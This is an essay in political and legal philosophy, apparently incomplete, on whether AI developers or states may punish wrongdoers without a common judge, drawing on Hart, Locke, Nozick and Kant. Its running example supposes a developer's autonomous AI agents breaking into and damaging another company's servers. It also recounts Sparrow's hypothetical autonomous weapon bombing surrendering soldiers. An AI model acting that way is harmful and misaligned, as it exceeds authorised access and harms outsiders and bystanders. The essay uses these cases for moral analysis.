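# Can AI developers or states punish on their own authority?

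## What counts as punishment, and what a common judge adds

Inside a working state, someone who suffers a wrong can usually go to a court with authority over both sides. Between states, and often between companies in different countries, no such court exists or none can act in time. The injured party must then either put up with the harm or enforce its claim without a ruling, which lawyers call self-help. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people have a right to punish wrongdoers even without a state, and philosophers have disagreed about this since.

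The question now arises for artificial intelligence as well. Developers, meaning organisations that train AI models or run them as a service, operate systems that can harm outsiders. Both developers and governments can hit back by cutting another party off, blacklisting it or trying to disable its systems. Only some of these steps are punishment, and whether a step is punishment affects what would justify it.

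### Five responses to one injury

Suppose developer A runs AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and some of these agents break into and damage developer B's servers. (Something close to this happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.) A and B are in different countries, and no court has ruled on the case.

B can block the agents by changing passwords, filtering traffic and disconnecting the machines they have reached. This is defence, which means using force or obstruction to stop a present or imminent harm. B doesn't have to blame anyone to do this, since it would block a runaway program in the same way if nobody were at fault. B can also refuse to deal with A by closing the accounts through which A buys B's services, which withholds only what belongs to B. It can seek reparation by demanding that A pay for the damage.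 As an inducement, it can suspend a joint project until A brings the agents under control. Or it can punish A, which means making A suffer for what it did.

These responses have different aims but often involve the same outward act. Closing an account could serve almost any of these aims. Gardner (2008) points out in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility* that friends, colleagues and business partners regularly punish each other. They typically do it by withdrawing favours or co-operation. So B may describe closing an account as a business decision and still be punishing A.

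One test for punishment is whether B would consider its response a failure if it placed no burden on A. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* uses taxes as the standard contrast. A state would be happy to raise the same revenue without burdening anyone, but a punishment that burdened nobody would not do its job. By this test, blocking A's agents counts as defence, because B loses nothing if the block doesn't burden A. Inducement also has to burden A to work, so it needs a second test, which is whether B would stop once A complied. If A fixes its agents and pays the bill, and B keeps the accounts shut for another year because of what A did, B is punishing A. If B keeps them shut because it no longer trusts A, it is only refusing to deal with A. Real motives are mixed, and B's account of its own may be unreliable.

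The size of a burden is a poor guide to whether it is punishment. Gardner observes that a private lawsuit may make a wrongdoer suffer more than a criminal sentence for the same wrong, although the suffering in a lawsuit is a side effect. A repair bill could bankrupt A without being punishment, while a public rebuke with a one-week ban would be punishment even though it might hardly burden A at all.

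### Hart's definition and its missing authority

Most modern discussions start from a definition by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who drew on earlier work by Antony Flew. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, calls it arguably the classical definition and sets out its five elements:

1. Punishment involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant. For A, a year without services it relies on would qualify.
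2. It answers an offence against legal rules. Damaging someone's servers will often be one, but B might also be reacting to a breach of its terms of use, or to conduct that no law covers yet.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence. If B mistakes another company's agents for A's, it still punishes A, just as a court punishes a person whom it wrongly convicts.
4. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally. Losses that A suffers by accident while B rebuilds its servers do not count.
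5. An authority imposes and administers it, and the legal system whose rules the offender broke has set up that authority.

B does not meet the fifth element because no legal system has made it an authority over A. Hart meant the list to describe the "standard or central case" of punishment, and he classed punishment by anyone other than officials as "sub-standard or secondary".

Later writers added condemnation, which Hart left out. Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses it, and that this distinguishes punishment from parking tickets and demotions. If we add condemnation to Hart's definition and drop the legal offence and the authority, punishment is a burden that one party imposes on another to condemn a wrong it believes the other has done. Sanction is the broader term and covers any burden imposed in response to someone's conduct, whatever its purpose.

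There are good reasons to leave authority out of the definition of punishment. Thomsen describes a child who feels unfairly treated and refuses to speak to a parent for a week, and a mob that drags a convicted offender from jail and hangs her. It is not odd to call either one punishment. Parents, employers and courts usually hold authority over the people they punish, but Thomsen suspects this is because it is hard to impose anything on an unwilling person without power over them. Gardner also rejects Hart's ranking, but leaves open the weaker condition that a punisher must at least claim authority, as referees and religious leaders do without any help from the law. Under that condition, B would have to claim some standing to judge A, and a blow struck without such a claim would be mere retaliation.

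Even if Hart was right about the word "punishment", it would not follow that B may not shut A out. Hart himself supplied the reason while discussing another problem. Some philosophers had tried to answer the worry about punishing innocent people by saying that whatever happens to an innocent person is not punishment. Hart called this a "definitional stop". The treatment continues under another name, and someone still has to justify it. Gardner turns the objection against Hart's own fifth element. If only legal authorities can punish, B can shut A out for a year, announce that A deserves it, and accept that this is not punishment in the central sense. Whether B was entitled to do so remains open. Legal theorists mention authority to distinguish legal punishment from vigilantism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it takes a separate argument to show why the state should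 be the punisher, and the only one.

Mirzaeighazi (2024), in *Punishment Moralism*, rejects the wider lesson that philosophers have drawn from Hart, arguing that the danger of definitional stops is no reason to keep moral concepts out of the definition of punishment altogether. That may be correct, but B's act needs a justification under either kind of definition. Thomsen allows that a narrow definition can be convenient where it groups acts that share some morally important feature. The moral significance still comes from that feature rather than from the definition.

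### Four jobs of a common judge

If the meaning of "authority" doesn't settle the question, we can ask instead what an authority would add. In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) lists among the parts of a legal system courts that decide what the rules are and when someone has broken them, and that set the punishment or compensation. We can add a further function, ending the dispute, so that one side doesn't treat the other's sanction as a new wrong and retaliate. A common judge is a body with authority over both sides that can do these things for them.

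Each job can come before the sanction or after it:

| Job | Before B acts | After B has acted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | A tribunal traces the break-in to A's agents | B relies on its own logs, and a tribunal later checks them |
| Fixing the rule | A contract, statute or treaty already forbids the conduct | The tribunal decides whether the conduct was wrong at all |
| Setting the penalty | The tribunal decides how long a ban may last | The tribunal shortens the ban, or makes B pay for the excess |
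| Ending the dispute | A ruling binds both sides, and the sanction closes the matter | A ruling binds both sides, but A may have struck back meanwhile |

The jobs can be separated. Two developers could agree on rules in advance, leave each other free to act on their own evidence, and take any dispute about that evidence to an arbitrator later. The value of this later review depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the sanction. B can reopen an account and compensate A for the lost weeks, but B cannot return a model after destroying the only copy.

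A rule fixed only after the act raises a separate difficulty because it gives people no warning. Hart thought that the criminal law must give fair warning so that people can take its consequences into account when they decide what to do. Gardner accepts this for legal punishment but thinks that private punishers owe no such warning. Someone who loses friends by behaving badly, for example, cannot complain that nobody published the rule. But Gardner also notes that the law can influence far more people than a friend or a spouse can, which creates a temptation to make scapegoats and a need for extra constraints. An AI developer with millions of customers has some of the same reach, so the case for warning may extend to it even though it is private.

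Even if a judge must authorise a sanction, someone else can carry it out. Legal systems already divide the work among those who set the range of penalties, those who prosecute, those who pass sentence and those who run the prisons. Gardner argues that the rule of law requires law to limit and guide whoever punishes, and that this alone does not show that officials must do the punishing. A tribunal could authorise a ban and leave B to enforce it. Rules can also be enforced without judges. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a later chapter of the same book, Hart describes groups in which the community at large applies physical sanctions for breaches of custom, with no officials to administer them. He was inclined to call this a rudimentary form of law.

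### The system, the developer and the state

B's response can fall on the agents, on A, or on the state where A is based. B might delete the agents' running copies, ban A as a customer, or persuade its own government to restrict exports to A's whole country. Wider measures affect more people who had no part in the break-in. Thomsen considers a similar case, in which a soldier sneaks out of a training camp to eat at a diner and the instructor halves the next day's rations for everyone else in her squad. Thomsen has no firm view on whether the squad members are being punished for her act. The instructor may be punishing them for failing to stop her, if enforcing the rules was partly their job. The same reasoning applies to A's state. If it had a duty to supervise A and neglected it, a sanction can punish that neglect. If it had no such duty, the sanction is better described as pressure on A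 through bystanders.

Deleting the agents ends the damage, so it can be defence. It may also deprive A of a valuable product, so B can use it to punish A. It punishes the agents only if blaming them is appropriate. Some definitions of punishment allow for this. Nayfeld, who revises Hart's list but keeps its requirement of a legal authority, says that any "being" that faces a charge can be punished, though whether a machine can answer a charge is a separate question.

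Much of the argument about that goes back to a hypothetical case Robert Sparrow described in 2007, in which an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow concluded that nobody deserved punishment for it. The programmers had taken reasonable care and warned of the risk, the commander's orders had not determined the machine's choice, and the machine could not suffer in a way that would trouble anyone's conscience if it proved innocent.

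In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that a robot that works among people cannot run on fixed rules, because human behaviour is too hard to predict. It has to learn, partly from moral criticism. Since it will make mistakes, it needs an internal state that represents having done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that causes it to revise how it ranks its options. Cogley calls this state "machine guilt" and does not require it to feel like anything. On this account, people who blame someone mark an act as wrong and seek an acknowledgement from whoever did it. A robot that can act wrongly, register the criticism and report that it is changing can therefore respond to blame, and Cogley concludes that it can deserve blame within its own field of operation.

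Punishment is harder to defend, because Cogley concedes that true punishment requires harm and supposes that these robots feel no pain. Cogley therefore argues instead for "punishment*", which means destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. If deterrence, restored trust, condemnation and moral teaching are good reasons to punish people, Cogley says, they are also reasons to punish* machines. This reply to Sparrow is ingenious, but a destroyed robot cannot correct itself, so only other robots and human onlookers could learn from its destruction. Cogley also admits that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, which would make punishment* unnecessary. Cogley wrote that the robots under discussion were still a long way off.

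People may want to hold machines to account regardless. Cogley cites a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie judged a game of finding objects. Every player found at least the seven items needed to win, but Robovie insisted that each had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held the robot accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable at all. The experimenters secretly controlled Robovie throughout, so the result is evidence of how readily people blame, but not of whether the robot deserved it.

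Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that there is some reason to blame AI systems whether or not they are blameworthy, though other reasons may outweigh it. They go through the uses of blame among people and check which still apply when the target is a machine. Retribution probably does not, because it requires harm to the guilty party, and they doubt that blame can harm present or near-future systems. Changing behaviour might still apply, if a system can learn from criticism or if its engineers reprogram it in response. Protest and signalling apply most clearly. A pedestrian who condemns a self-driving car for putting speed before safety stands up for pedestrians and shows bystanders which norms matter, even if the car registers nothing.

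This gives B a reason to denounce A's agents in public, but it does not make deleting them a punishment of the agents, because blame fails in the one use that depends on harming its target. Unless the agents themselves can be made worse off, the burden of losing them falls on A, and B has to justify imposing it on A.

For each kind of response and each target, does the response's legitimacy depend on a common judge doing any of the four jobs? If it does, must the judge finish before the sanction begins, or is a review afterwards enough? Hardly anyone would make B wait for a ruling before changing its passwords. It is less clear whether B must wait before imposing a year-long ban that it openly calls deserved, or before trying to disable A's systems on A's own machines.

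## The case for a right to punish that anyone may hold

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke argued that people who live under no common government may punish wrongdoers on their own judgement. He called their condition the state of nature, and he thought the rulers of independent countries are always in it because no one has authority over them. In his view, people leave the state of nature only by agreeing to form a single political community, so treaties do not end it. Two strangers who strike a bargain on a desert island have to keep their word, but they are still in the state of nature. By the same reasoning, two countries that signed a treaty on AI would still be in the state of nature towards each other.

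### From a law of nature to a right of everyone

Locke's argument runs through sections 7 to 13 of the book and rests on a moral premise from section 6:

1. A moral law binds people even where there is no government. Reason shows that all are equal and independent, so nobody ought to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke calls this the law of nature.
2. This law would be useless if nobody had a right to enforce it. Somebody must therefore have a right to punish those who break it.
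3. Nobody has natural authority over anyone else. If one person may punish a breach, everyone may.
4. States punish foreigners who commit crimes on their territory, although their laws have no authority over people outside the community that made them. A state's right over a foreigner cannot come from the foreigner's consent, so it must be the right that every person has over every other.
5. The right has limits. A punisher must follow calm reason instead of anger, and may impose only as much as reparation and restraint require.

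A law without punishers might still be useful. B can block A's agents, close A's accounts and demand payment for the damage, which gives A some reason to control its agents even if nobody punishes it. Locke has to assume that such measures are too weak, and they may be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a break-in gains the intruder $100,000 and does $100,000 of damage, and that victims trace one intruder in four. If traced intruders only pay for the damage, an intruder pays $25,000 on average, and breaking in remains profitable. To make it unprofitable, the total burden on a traced intruder has to exceed $400,000.

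The same figures show how loose Locke's limit is. He says a penalty must be proportionate to the offence, but he measures proportion by what it takes to make the offence "an ill bargain to the offender", lead the offender to repent and deter others. In the example, that means a burden of more than four times the damage, and the figure grows as detection gets worse. A punisher that believes nearly all intruders escape could justify an enormous penalty for the one it traces.

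Equality alone does not give everyone a right to punish every wrong, since people would be just as equal if each could punish only the wrongs they had suffered themselves. Locke therefore adds that every crime is "a trespass against the whole species". In his view, offenders have shown that they do not live by reason, which makes them dangerous to everybody, and everybody has a right to protect mankind.

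Pomona College's *Locke on Rights* (2024), a set of lecture notes, identifies a second source of the right to punish in Locke's book. Criminals forfeit their rights against harm, so other people no longer have a duty not to harm them. According to further notes from Pomona College, the philosopher A. John Simmons prefers this second source because the protection of mankind would not explain a right to punish every crime, including those that hardly threaten mankind, such as a single theft of a coat.

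Forfeiture raises its own puzzle because Locke denied that people can give anyone the power to kill or enslave them, even by consent, yet thought they can lose their protection against both by committing a crime. He also wavered over how much a criminal loses. In some passages he compares the murderer to a lion or a tiger that anyone may destroy, while in others he says the punishment must fit the crime and the offender can repent and rejoin society. Pomona College favours the milder reading, on which people forfeit more for worse crimes.

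### Foreigners who never consented

Locke wrote that the lawmakers of England, France or Holland have no authority over an Indian. If their magistrates may still punish one, he argued, critics who deny the natural right to punish must explain where that power comes from.

Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, had used the same argument around 1605 in a treatise on the capture of enemy ships, which stayed in manuscript until the nineteenth century. In *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), he argued that a sovereign has a right to punish grave breaches of natural law, including those by another state, even when the victims are not the sovereign's own subjects. He thought that individuals had held this right first, and that sovereigns kept it after people founded states and courts because sovereigns answer to nobody.

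Locke's later chapters weaken his challenge. He says that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws while doing so. On this account, a foreigner who robs someone in London has consented to English law, and English courts need no natural right to punish him. The challenge still applies to people who do harm from abroad. A never entered B's country, and its agents did the damage over a network. If B's state may punish A for that, the right to do so cannot come from tacit consent. But a critic could answer the challenge by denying that B's state may punish A at all, and allowing it only to defend itself and demand repair.

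### Punishment for all, reparation for the victim

In Locke's scheme, anyone may punish a crime, but only the injured person may claim compensation, which others may help to collect. He uses this to explain why a magistrate can pardon a crime but cannot cancel the compensation due to the victim. Suppose A and B had no government over them and a third developer, C, learned of the break-in. C could punish A even if C had lost nothing. It could also help B recover the cost of the servers, but it could not claim that money for itself or excuse A from paying it.

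If everyone holds the right, several people may use it against the same wrongdoer. Suppose A deserves at most a one-month ban, and ten companies each ban A for a month, one after another. Each company has kept to the limit, but A has served ten months. Locke's rule of proportion only makes sense if it applies to the total, in which case the first ban uses up the right and the other nine wrong A. To respect the rule, the companies would have to know about each other's bans and agree on how much they add up to, and nobody in the state of nature has the job of tracking the total.

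### Judges in their own case

Locke raised the best-known objection himself. If everyone may punish, people will judge their own cases, favoring themselves and their friends out of self-love and punishing others too harshly out of anger. He agreed that these evils must be great and that civil government is the proper remedy. But he replied that absolute monarchs are human too, and that a king whom nobody may question also judges his own case, with a multitude at his command. Locke preferred the state of nature to absolute monarchy because in the state of nature nobody has to submit to another person's unjust will, and anyone who judges badly is answerable to the rest of mankind.

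This reply works against defenders of absolute monarchy, who were Locke's opponents. It gives no reason to let B judge its own case where a fair court could hear it, and Locke never claimed that it did. In sections 124 to 126 he describes three things that people lack without a government:

- They lack a settled and known law that they have all accepted. Locke thought the law of nature plain enough, but people do not study it, and their interests keep them from applying it to themselves.
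- They lack a known and impartial judge. People punish too harshly in their own cases and care too little about other people's.
- They often lack the power to carry out a just sentence. Offenders resist if they can, which makes punishing them dangerous and sometimes fatal.

His remark about other people's cases limits how far leaving punishment to outsiders can cure bias. C would judge A more fairly than B would, but C also has less reason to investigate the break-in or to risk A's retaliation. The lack of power also affects people unequally. Everyone has the same right to punish, but a small company can rarely use it against a large one, so in practice the right is most useful to powerful parties, who need it less than anyone else.

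### Unreliable enforcers

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether a state could grow out of Locke's state of nature without violating anyone's rights. In his account, people pay firms, which he calls protective agencies, to defend them, judge disputes and punish those who wrong them. One agency, or a federation of agencies, comes to dominate a territory. A few independents refuse to join and keep enforcing their own rights.

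On Locke's view, an independent may punish a client of the dominant agency who has done wrong, so the agency needs a justification for stopping independents from doing so. Nozick's justification is the risk of error. Punishing people violates their rights unless they are guilty, so a punisher must first establish guilt as well as anyone in its position could. People may resist an unreliable or unfair procedure, and they can authorise their agency to resist for them. The agency may therefore announce that it will punish anyone who uses such a procedure on its clients.

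Suppose B identifies the right intruder from its logs eight times in ten. Two of every ten companies it punished on that evidence would then be innocent. Under Nozick's principle, A need not accept punishment based on such unreliable evidence, and could demand that B find better evidence first. In the meantime, B may still protect itself by changing its passwords.

A ban on private enforcement also harms independents who would have punished only the guilty, because it leaves them unprotected against the agency's clients. Nozick requires the agency to compensate them for this disadvantage. The cheapest way to do so will usually be to protect them in their disputes with its clients. The agency then protects everyone in the territory and decides who may use force there, so Nozick counts it as a minimal state.

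Nozick claims no special right for the dominant agency. Everyone may resist unreliable procedures, but only the agency is strong enough to enforce its judgment of which procedures are unreliable. Locke's worry about bias therefore applies to the agency too, because it judges its own methods as well as its rivals'. The worry is more serious between states. A powerful country could declare foreign evidence against its developers unreliable and forbid weaker countries to act on it. Nozick's rule on compensation would at least require the powerful country to protect the weaker ones against its developers, and a country that did not do so could not use his argument.

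### Whether a state's right can be exclusive

Locke had a simpler explanation of why citizens may not punish one another. When they join a political community, they give up all their power to punish and agree to help the state use it. On Pomona College's reading, the state's permission to punish comes from the protection of mankind and the criminal's forfeiture, just as an individual's does, and the agreement only makes this permission exclusive. Locke also thought that nobody can transfer a power he lacks, so the state cannot gain more power than its members had.

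If anyone may punish wrongdoers, then a state may too, but it has a monopoly on punishment only over people who have actually consented to give up their own right to punish. Hardly anyone has. Simmons (1991), in *Locke and the right to punish*, accepts that someone who has not given up this right and punishes a thief in proportion to the theft does not take over a right that belongs to the state.

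Christopher Heath Wellman, who defends forfeiture in *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment* (2017), reaches a conclusion more favourable to the state without relying on consent. He justifies states by the dangers from which they rescue people, and they can do this only if private persons leave enforcement to them. A vigilante who punishes a guilty person therefore wrongs fellow citizens, by undermining an institution they all need, but does not wrong the offender, who has forfeited the right to complain. This is a good reason to obey a state that does its job, but a weaker reason not to punish a wrongdoer abroad whom no working institution can reach.

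Douglas Husak thinks the state's monopoly on punishment is a fiction. Mendlow (2022), in *On the State's Exclusive Right to Punish*, traces this view to a more modest premise than Locke's, that persons "and other entities" may impose stigmatising deprivations on those who wrong them. On that premise, a wronged party may punish the wrongdoer, but a third party has no standing to do so merely because it disapproves. Bibas (2021), in *Victims Versus the State's Monopoly on Punishment?*, warns against replacing the state's monopoly with one for victims. Bibas argues that crimes wrong communities as well as victims, so both have a stake in punishment, and that the state helps to make punishment more equal and less arbitrary.

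B's own position is weaker than this may suggest. Locke held that a political community faces the rest of mankind as one body, and that the public manages any dispute between a member and an outsider. If B has joined such a community, the community's government may punish A, but B may not. B is also a company, created by some state's law, so it is hard to see how it could itself hold a right that people have before any state exists. It could perhaps hold the right on behalf of its owners or staff, but they may have given theirs up. Husak's premise covers B more easily, because he does not limit the right to natural persons.

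### Authority for the victim

Husak's premise that suffering a wrong gives someone power over the wrongdoer still needs a defence. *The Unilateral Authority Theory of Punishment* (Child, 2023) starts with what a right-holder can do before any wrong occurs. A right marks a boundary that its holder can lift on terms they set. A car's owner can give it away, or ask a low price or an absurdly high one, and a buyer who dislikes the price can walk away. Child calls these terms the conditions of interaction.

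According to Child, when a thief takes a car without negotiating, the owner keeps authority over the terms, but the thief loses the ability to bargain over them or refuse. The owner alone can then set the terms, which may include punishment but may equally be compensation, rehabilitation or nothing at all.

Child differs from Wellman about what the wrongdoer forfeits. A claim-right against punishment places a duty on others not to punish its holder, and an immunity means that others have no power to remove that claim-right. On the plain forfeiture view, a thief loses the claim-right on committing the theft, and then has no complaint against anyone who imposes an appropriate punishment, whether that is the owner, a court or a passer-by. Child rejects this view because it makes vigilantism so hard to rule out. He thinks the thief loses only the immunity. The claim-right remains until someone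 with authority removes it, and a passer-by who punishes the thief before then violates it. Within a state, the state has this authority and exercises it by convicting and sentencing the thief.

Child argues that the victim's decision matters even when a wrongdoer tries to make amends. Suppose A has wronged B and, without consulting B, sends a generous payment for the damage. The money may cover every loss, but on Child's view it does not settle the wrong, because A has again bypassed B's will. If B accepts the same sum as a settlement, the matter is closed. Child makes a similar point against Victor Tadros, who argues that wrongdoers owe their victims protection from future harm and that punishing them provides it by deterring others. An assault victim may prefer that the attacker take part in a restorative justice process, and Child thinks it would be perverse to rule this out on the ground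 that it is the wrong kind of remedy.

Child's theory treats the break-in differently from Locke's in two ways. First, an intruder who crosses a boundary by accident, or with some other good excuse, may owe compensation but is not liable to punishment, so B would have to show that A was at least careless with its agents. Second, C could not punish A just because A had done wrong. Outsiders may exercise a victim's authority when the victim is dead or unable to act, and they must then try to do what the victim would have wanted. If B prefers to settle, C may not impose a ban.

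Child is less successful in explaining how severely a victim may punish. Before any wrong, people may demand whatever they like in return for letting someone pinch them, since nobody has to accept. If a victim may impose the same demand afterwards, an offender could lose a fortune or even his life over a pinch. Child replies that some rights may limit what can be demanded from the start, that less culpable wrongdoers may be less liable, and that a general duty of humanity forbids extreme penalties. He declines to add a separate rule of proportionality because it would be ad hoc. Finally, he argues that people should leave the state of nature for a state whose laws fix consistent penalties in advance, and concedes that the worry about excessive discretion is well founded until they do. The worry therefore remains for countries, which have no such state above them.

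### Punishers who disagree

The problems with private punishment discussed so far are bias, bad evidence and excessive severity. In *Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature*, Barrett (2019) uses game theory to argue that we need government mainly to keep the peace among people who disagree about morality, more than to restrain the wicked or the relentlessly selfish. Hobbes expected the state of nature to be a war of all against all, while Locke thought only that peace in it would be insecure. Barrett compares both accounts with evidence from public goods games, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a common fund that benefits the whole group. In versions with punishment, they can also pay to reduce another player's earnings.

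Honest people who disagree about fairness could end up punishing each other, even if neither is greedy or mistaken about the facts. In an invented example, one player has $100 and another has $40. The richer player thinks it fair that both contribute $20. The poorer player thinks it fair that both contribute half of what they have, which would be $50 and $20. Both put in $20. The poorer player thinks the richer one is shirking and imposes a fine. The richer player, believing $20 was fair, sees the fine as an unjust attack and fines the poorer player in turn. The poorer player sees this as a second offence by someone who refuses to accept a deserved penalty. In real experiments, players do sometimes retaliate against those who punish them.

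Developers could come into conflict in the same way. Developer A may believe that testing other companies' servers for weaknesses is legitimate research, while Developer B considers any uninvited test a break-in. B punishes A with a ban, and A, believing it has done nothing wrong, punishes B for the ban.

This kind of disagreement is a harder problem for Locke than bias, because he thought the law of nature was plain to anyone who consults reason. He blamed disputes about it on self-interest and lack of study. If careful and impartial people still disagree, everyone's right to enforce the law of nature becomes in practice a right to enforce their own version of it. Nozick's demand for reliable procedures doesn't solve the problem, since even perfect logs would show only what A's agents did, not whether it was wrong. Child's theory has the same problem. If A and B each believe that the other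 violated their rights first, each will claim sole authority to set terms for the other.

A Lockean can accept most of Barrett's diagnosis. Locke himself listed the lack of a settled and agreed law first among the defects of life without government, and this lack is a reason to create a government, whatever causes the disagreement. It does not show that people have no right to punish before a government exists. People who disagree about the boundaries of property may all agree that murder is wrong, and their disagreement does not protect a murderer from punishment. The best Lockean reply is therefore to keep the right but let people punish without a judge only where the offender's own standards condemn the act. For example, if A prosecutes or expels those who wreck its servers, it cannot sincerely claim that its own agents may wreck B's. Where the rule itself is in dispute, people may still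 defend themselves, refuse to deal with the other side and ask for reparation, but they should offer to let an impartial third party decide before they punish.

This restriction prevents many of the feuds that Barrett's argument predicts, but someone must still decide what the offender's standards are, and offenders have a motive to claim new ones after the event. It also protects offenders whose standards are bad enough to permit what they did. A developer that openly considers it acceptable to attack any unsecured server would escape punishment for doing so, while a more scrupulous developer would not. A Lockean could respond by appealing to what any reasonable person would condemn. But B would then be relying on its own view of what is reasonable, and Kant argued that no one's private judgement can bind an equal in this way.

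## The case for leaving punishment to public institutions

Locke thought people need a government because they judge badly in their own cases and often cannot enforce their judgments. Immanuel Kant thought they would need one even if they judged well. In sections 41 to 44 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argues that where people disagree about their rights and no judge is competent to decide, one party's will cannot bind another, however good that party's motives.

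### Why one party's will does not bind another

In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein (2009) divides Kant's reasoning into three arguments, all about acquired rights. These are rights, such as property and contractual rights, that people have only because somebody did something to gain them. Kant treats the right over one's own body separately because nobody has to do anything to gain it.

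One argument, from Kant, is that one person can create duties for others only under a general rule that everyone has authorised. Someone who fences off unowned land, for example, puts everybody else under a new duty to keep off it, even while the owner is away, and it is not obvious why an act they had no part in should bind them. Simmons objects that people change one another's situation all the time, for example by buying a rare stamp that other collectors were saving up for. Ripstein replies that the disappointed collectors have no new duty, because they already had to leave the stamp alone when the seller owned it.

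If B closes A's account, A, like the disappointed collectors, has lost something it hoped for but has no new duty, so B needs no special authority. If B instead declares that A must pay a fine and stop training models for six months, B is claiming a power to create duties for A, and no private party has that power. A demand that A pay for repairs creates no new right because, as Ripstein explains, compensation only gives victims back what they already had, but B may still lack the authority to enforce it.

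The argument about enforcement would apply even if everyone knew who owned what. Kant holds that people have no enforceable duty to leave others' property alone unless they have some assurance that others will leave theirs alone. Without it, those who hold back let other people's choices decide what happens to their own goods. Anyone who uses force to recover property without that assurance is imposing their will on another person, who may rightfully resist, so they cannot have had a right to use force. Ripstein takes this to undercut the private enforcement on which Locke's theory depends. Only a public body that guarantees everyone a remedy can supply the assurance.

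The remaining argument is that a rule cannot settle how it applies to a particular case, since any rule for applying it would need a further rule. Two neighbours may agree that each owns a field and honestly disagree about where the boundary runs. If each had to respect only the boundary they believed in, each one's rights would depend on the other's opinion. They need an objective standard, which neither can supply alone. A court can supply it because everyone has authorised the court to decide, and its decision is final even if it is mistaken.

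Ripstein limits this argument to real disputes about rights. Someone who "disagrees" that murder is forbidden does not raise one, and nobody has a right to obey only the laws they accept. So A could not escape responsibility by announcing that it considers all attacks on servers legitimate. But an honest disagreement about whether an uninvited security test is a break-in does need a judge.

Kant gives the three tasks to a separate legislature, executive and court. He thinks a body that can change the rule in response to a particular case is using force rather than applying law. A public office could therefore fail Kant's test too. A ministry that wrote a rule about AI, found that A had broken it and set the penalty, with no court to check it, would be in much the same position as B.

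### A punisher who makes no mistakes

If B's logs were flawless, its staff felt no anger, and it knew exactly what length of ban a fair court would impose, A would have no complaint under Nozick's demand for a reliable procedure. Kant's objection would remain, since he says the problem arises "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". Even though B's verdict was correct, A would have no duty to accept it as a judgment.

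Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, describes a prison official who believes a defendant deserves a certain punishment and starts to impose it before the court has passed sentence. Even if the court later orders exactly that punishment, the law treats the official as an unjustified vigilante, although punishing offenders is her job and she got the punishment right. Similarly, police officers normally need a judge's permission before they search a home, however sure they are of finding evidence.

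This shows that accuracy is not enough when an official bypasses an existing court, but not that punishment is wrong where no court exists. Thorburn's theory also allows more private action than the example suggests. When the law authorizes private citizens to use force, Thorburn regards them as temporarily public officials. On that view, a statute could empower B to suspend A, and B would be acting for the public as long as it stayed within the statute.

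Harel (2007), in *Why Only the State May Inflict Criminal Sanctions*, argues that when the state punishes, the burden it imposes rests on its own judgement that the act was wrong and the burden is appropriate. A private person who imposes the same burden acts on reasons she thinks sufficient, so her sanction has no connection with the state's judgement. Harel adds that the state may not approve such a sanction afterwards, because that would give her private opinion undue weight.

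If Harel is right, review after the fact can stop B's ban or make B compensate A, but it cannot turn the ban into a public punishment. A tribunal could, however, examine the break-in afresh without relying on B's opinion, decide that A deserved a ban, and order one itself, counting the months already served. Harel's argument therefore seems to rule out public punishment by a tribunal that only checks whether B was reasonable, but not by one that decides the whole case again.

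*Consequences Matter More*, which defends judging public and private prisons by their results, makes two objections to Harel. The first is that private agents can realise the features he thinks only public agents can. The second is that even if only state employees can "punish", a society might prefer private "schpunishment" if it worked better. This second objection repeats Hart's complaint about definitional stops, and to answer it Harel has to show that the state's judgement matters morally.

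G. W. F. Hegel argued in *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821) that revenge can be just in its content, because the offender may get exactly what he deserves, but is defective in its form, because one person is imposing his own will on another. The person who suffers it sees a new injury, which he or his family then avenges, and the feud can last for generations. A judge who acts for the law and has no personal interest in the case can punish without starting another round of revenge. On this account, the state's judgement matters because the offender can recognise it as something other than the victim's will. Offenders do not always recognise it, and a court that favours one side may look to the other like another avenger.

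### Standing to demand an answer

People who blame someone usually claim standing, meaning a position that entitles them to call that person to account. R. A. Duff bases the criminal law on this standing. According to Gabriel Mendlow's *On the State's Exclusive Right to Punish*, Duff compares criminal law to a political community's code of ethics. Medical boards discipline doctors for fraud or drunk driving because such conduct is inconsistent with the profession's values, and universities discipline students for plagiarism. In the same way, a state may punish murder because murder violates values its members need in order to live together as citizens.

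On Duff's view, offenders answer for their crimes to their political community, not to any offended vigilante. If A and B belong to different countries, it is unclear which community A must answer to. B's country can claim that role because the damage occurred there, and A's country can claim it because A is a member. B could call A to account for the injury to B, but not on behalf of either public. Developers might also form a professional body with its own code, to which A would answer if it joined.

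Thorburn thinks Duff's comparison fails to explain coercion. In *Constitutionalism and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, he points out that friends, churches and clubs can call their members to account for some wrongs without having authority to punish them coercively. This seems right, and it means B could have standing to condemn A without having authority to use force against A.

A state can also lack the standing to blame offenders. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019) argue in *Injustice and the right to punish* that injustice can undermine this standing, which is a problem for theories that base punishment on the state's moral authority. A government that itself breaks into foreign companies' servers would have trouble condemning A for doing the same, even if it could still justify stopping A's agents. Leaving punishment to public institutions therefore solves the problem of authority only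 if those institutions are reasonably just.

### Sanctions that infringe rights

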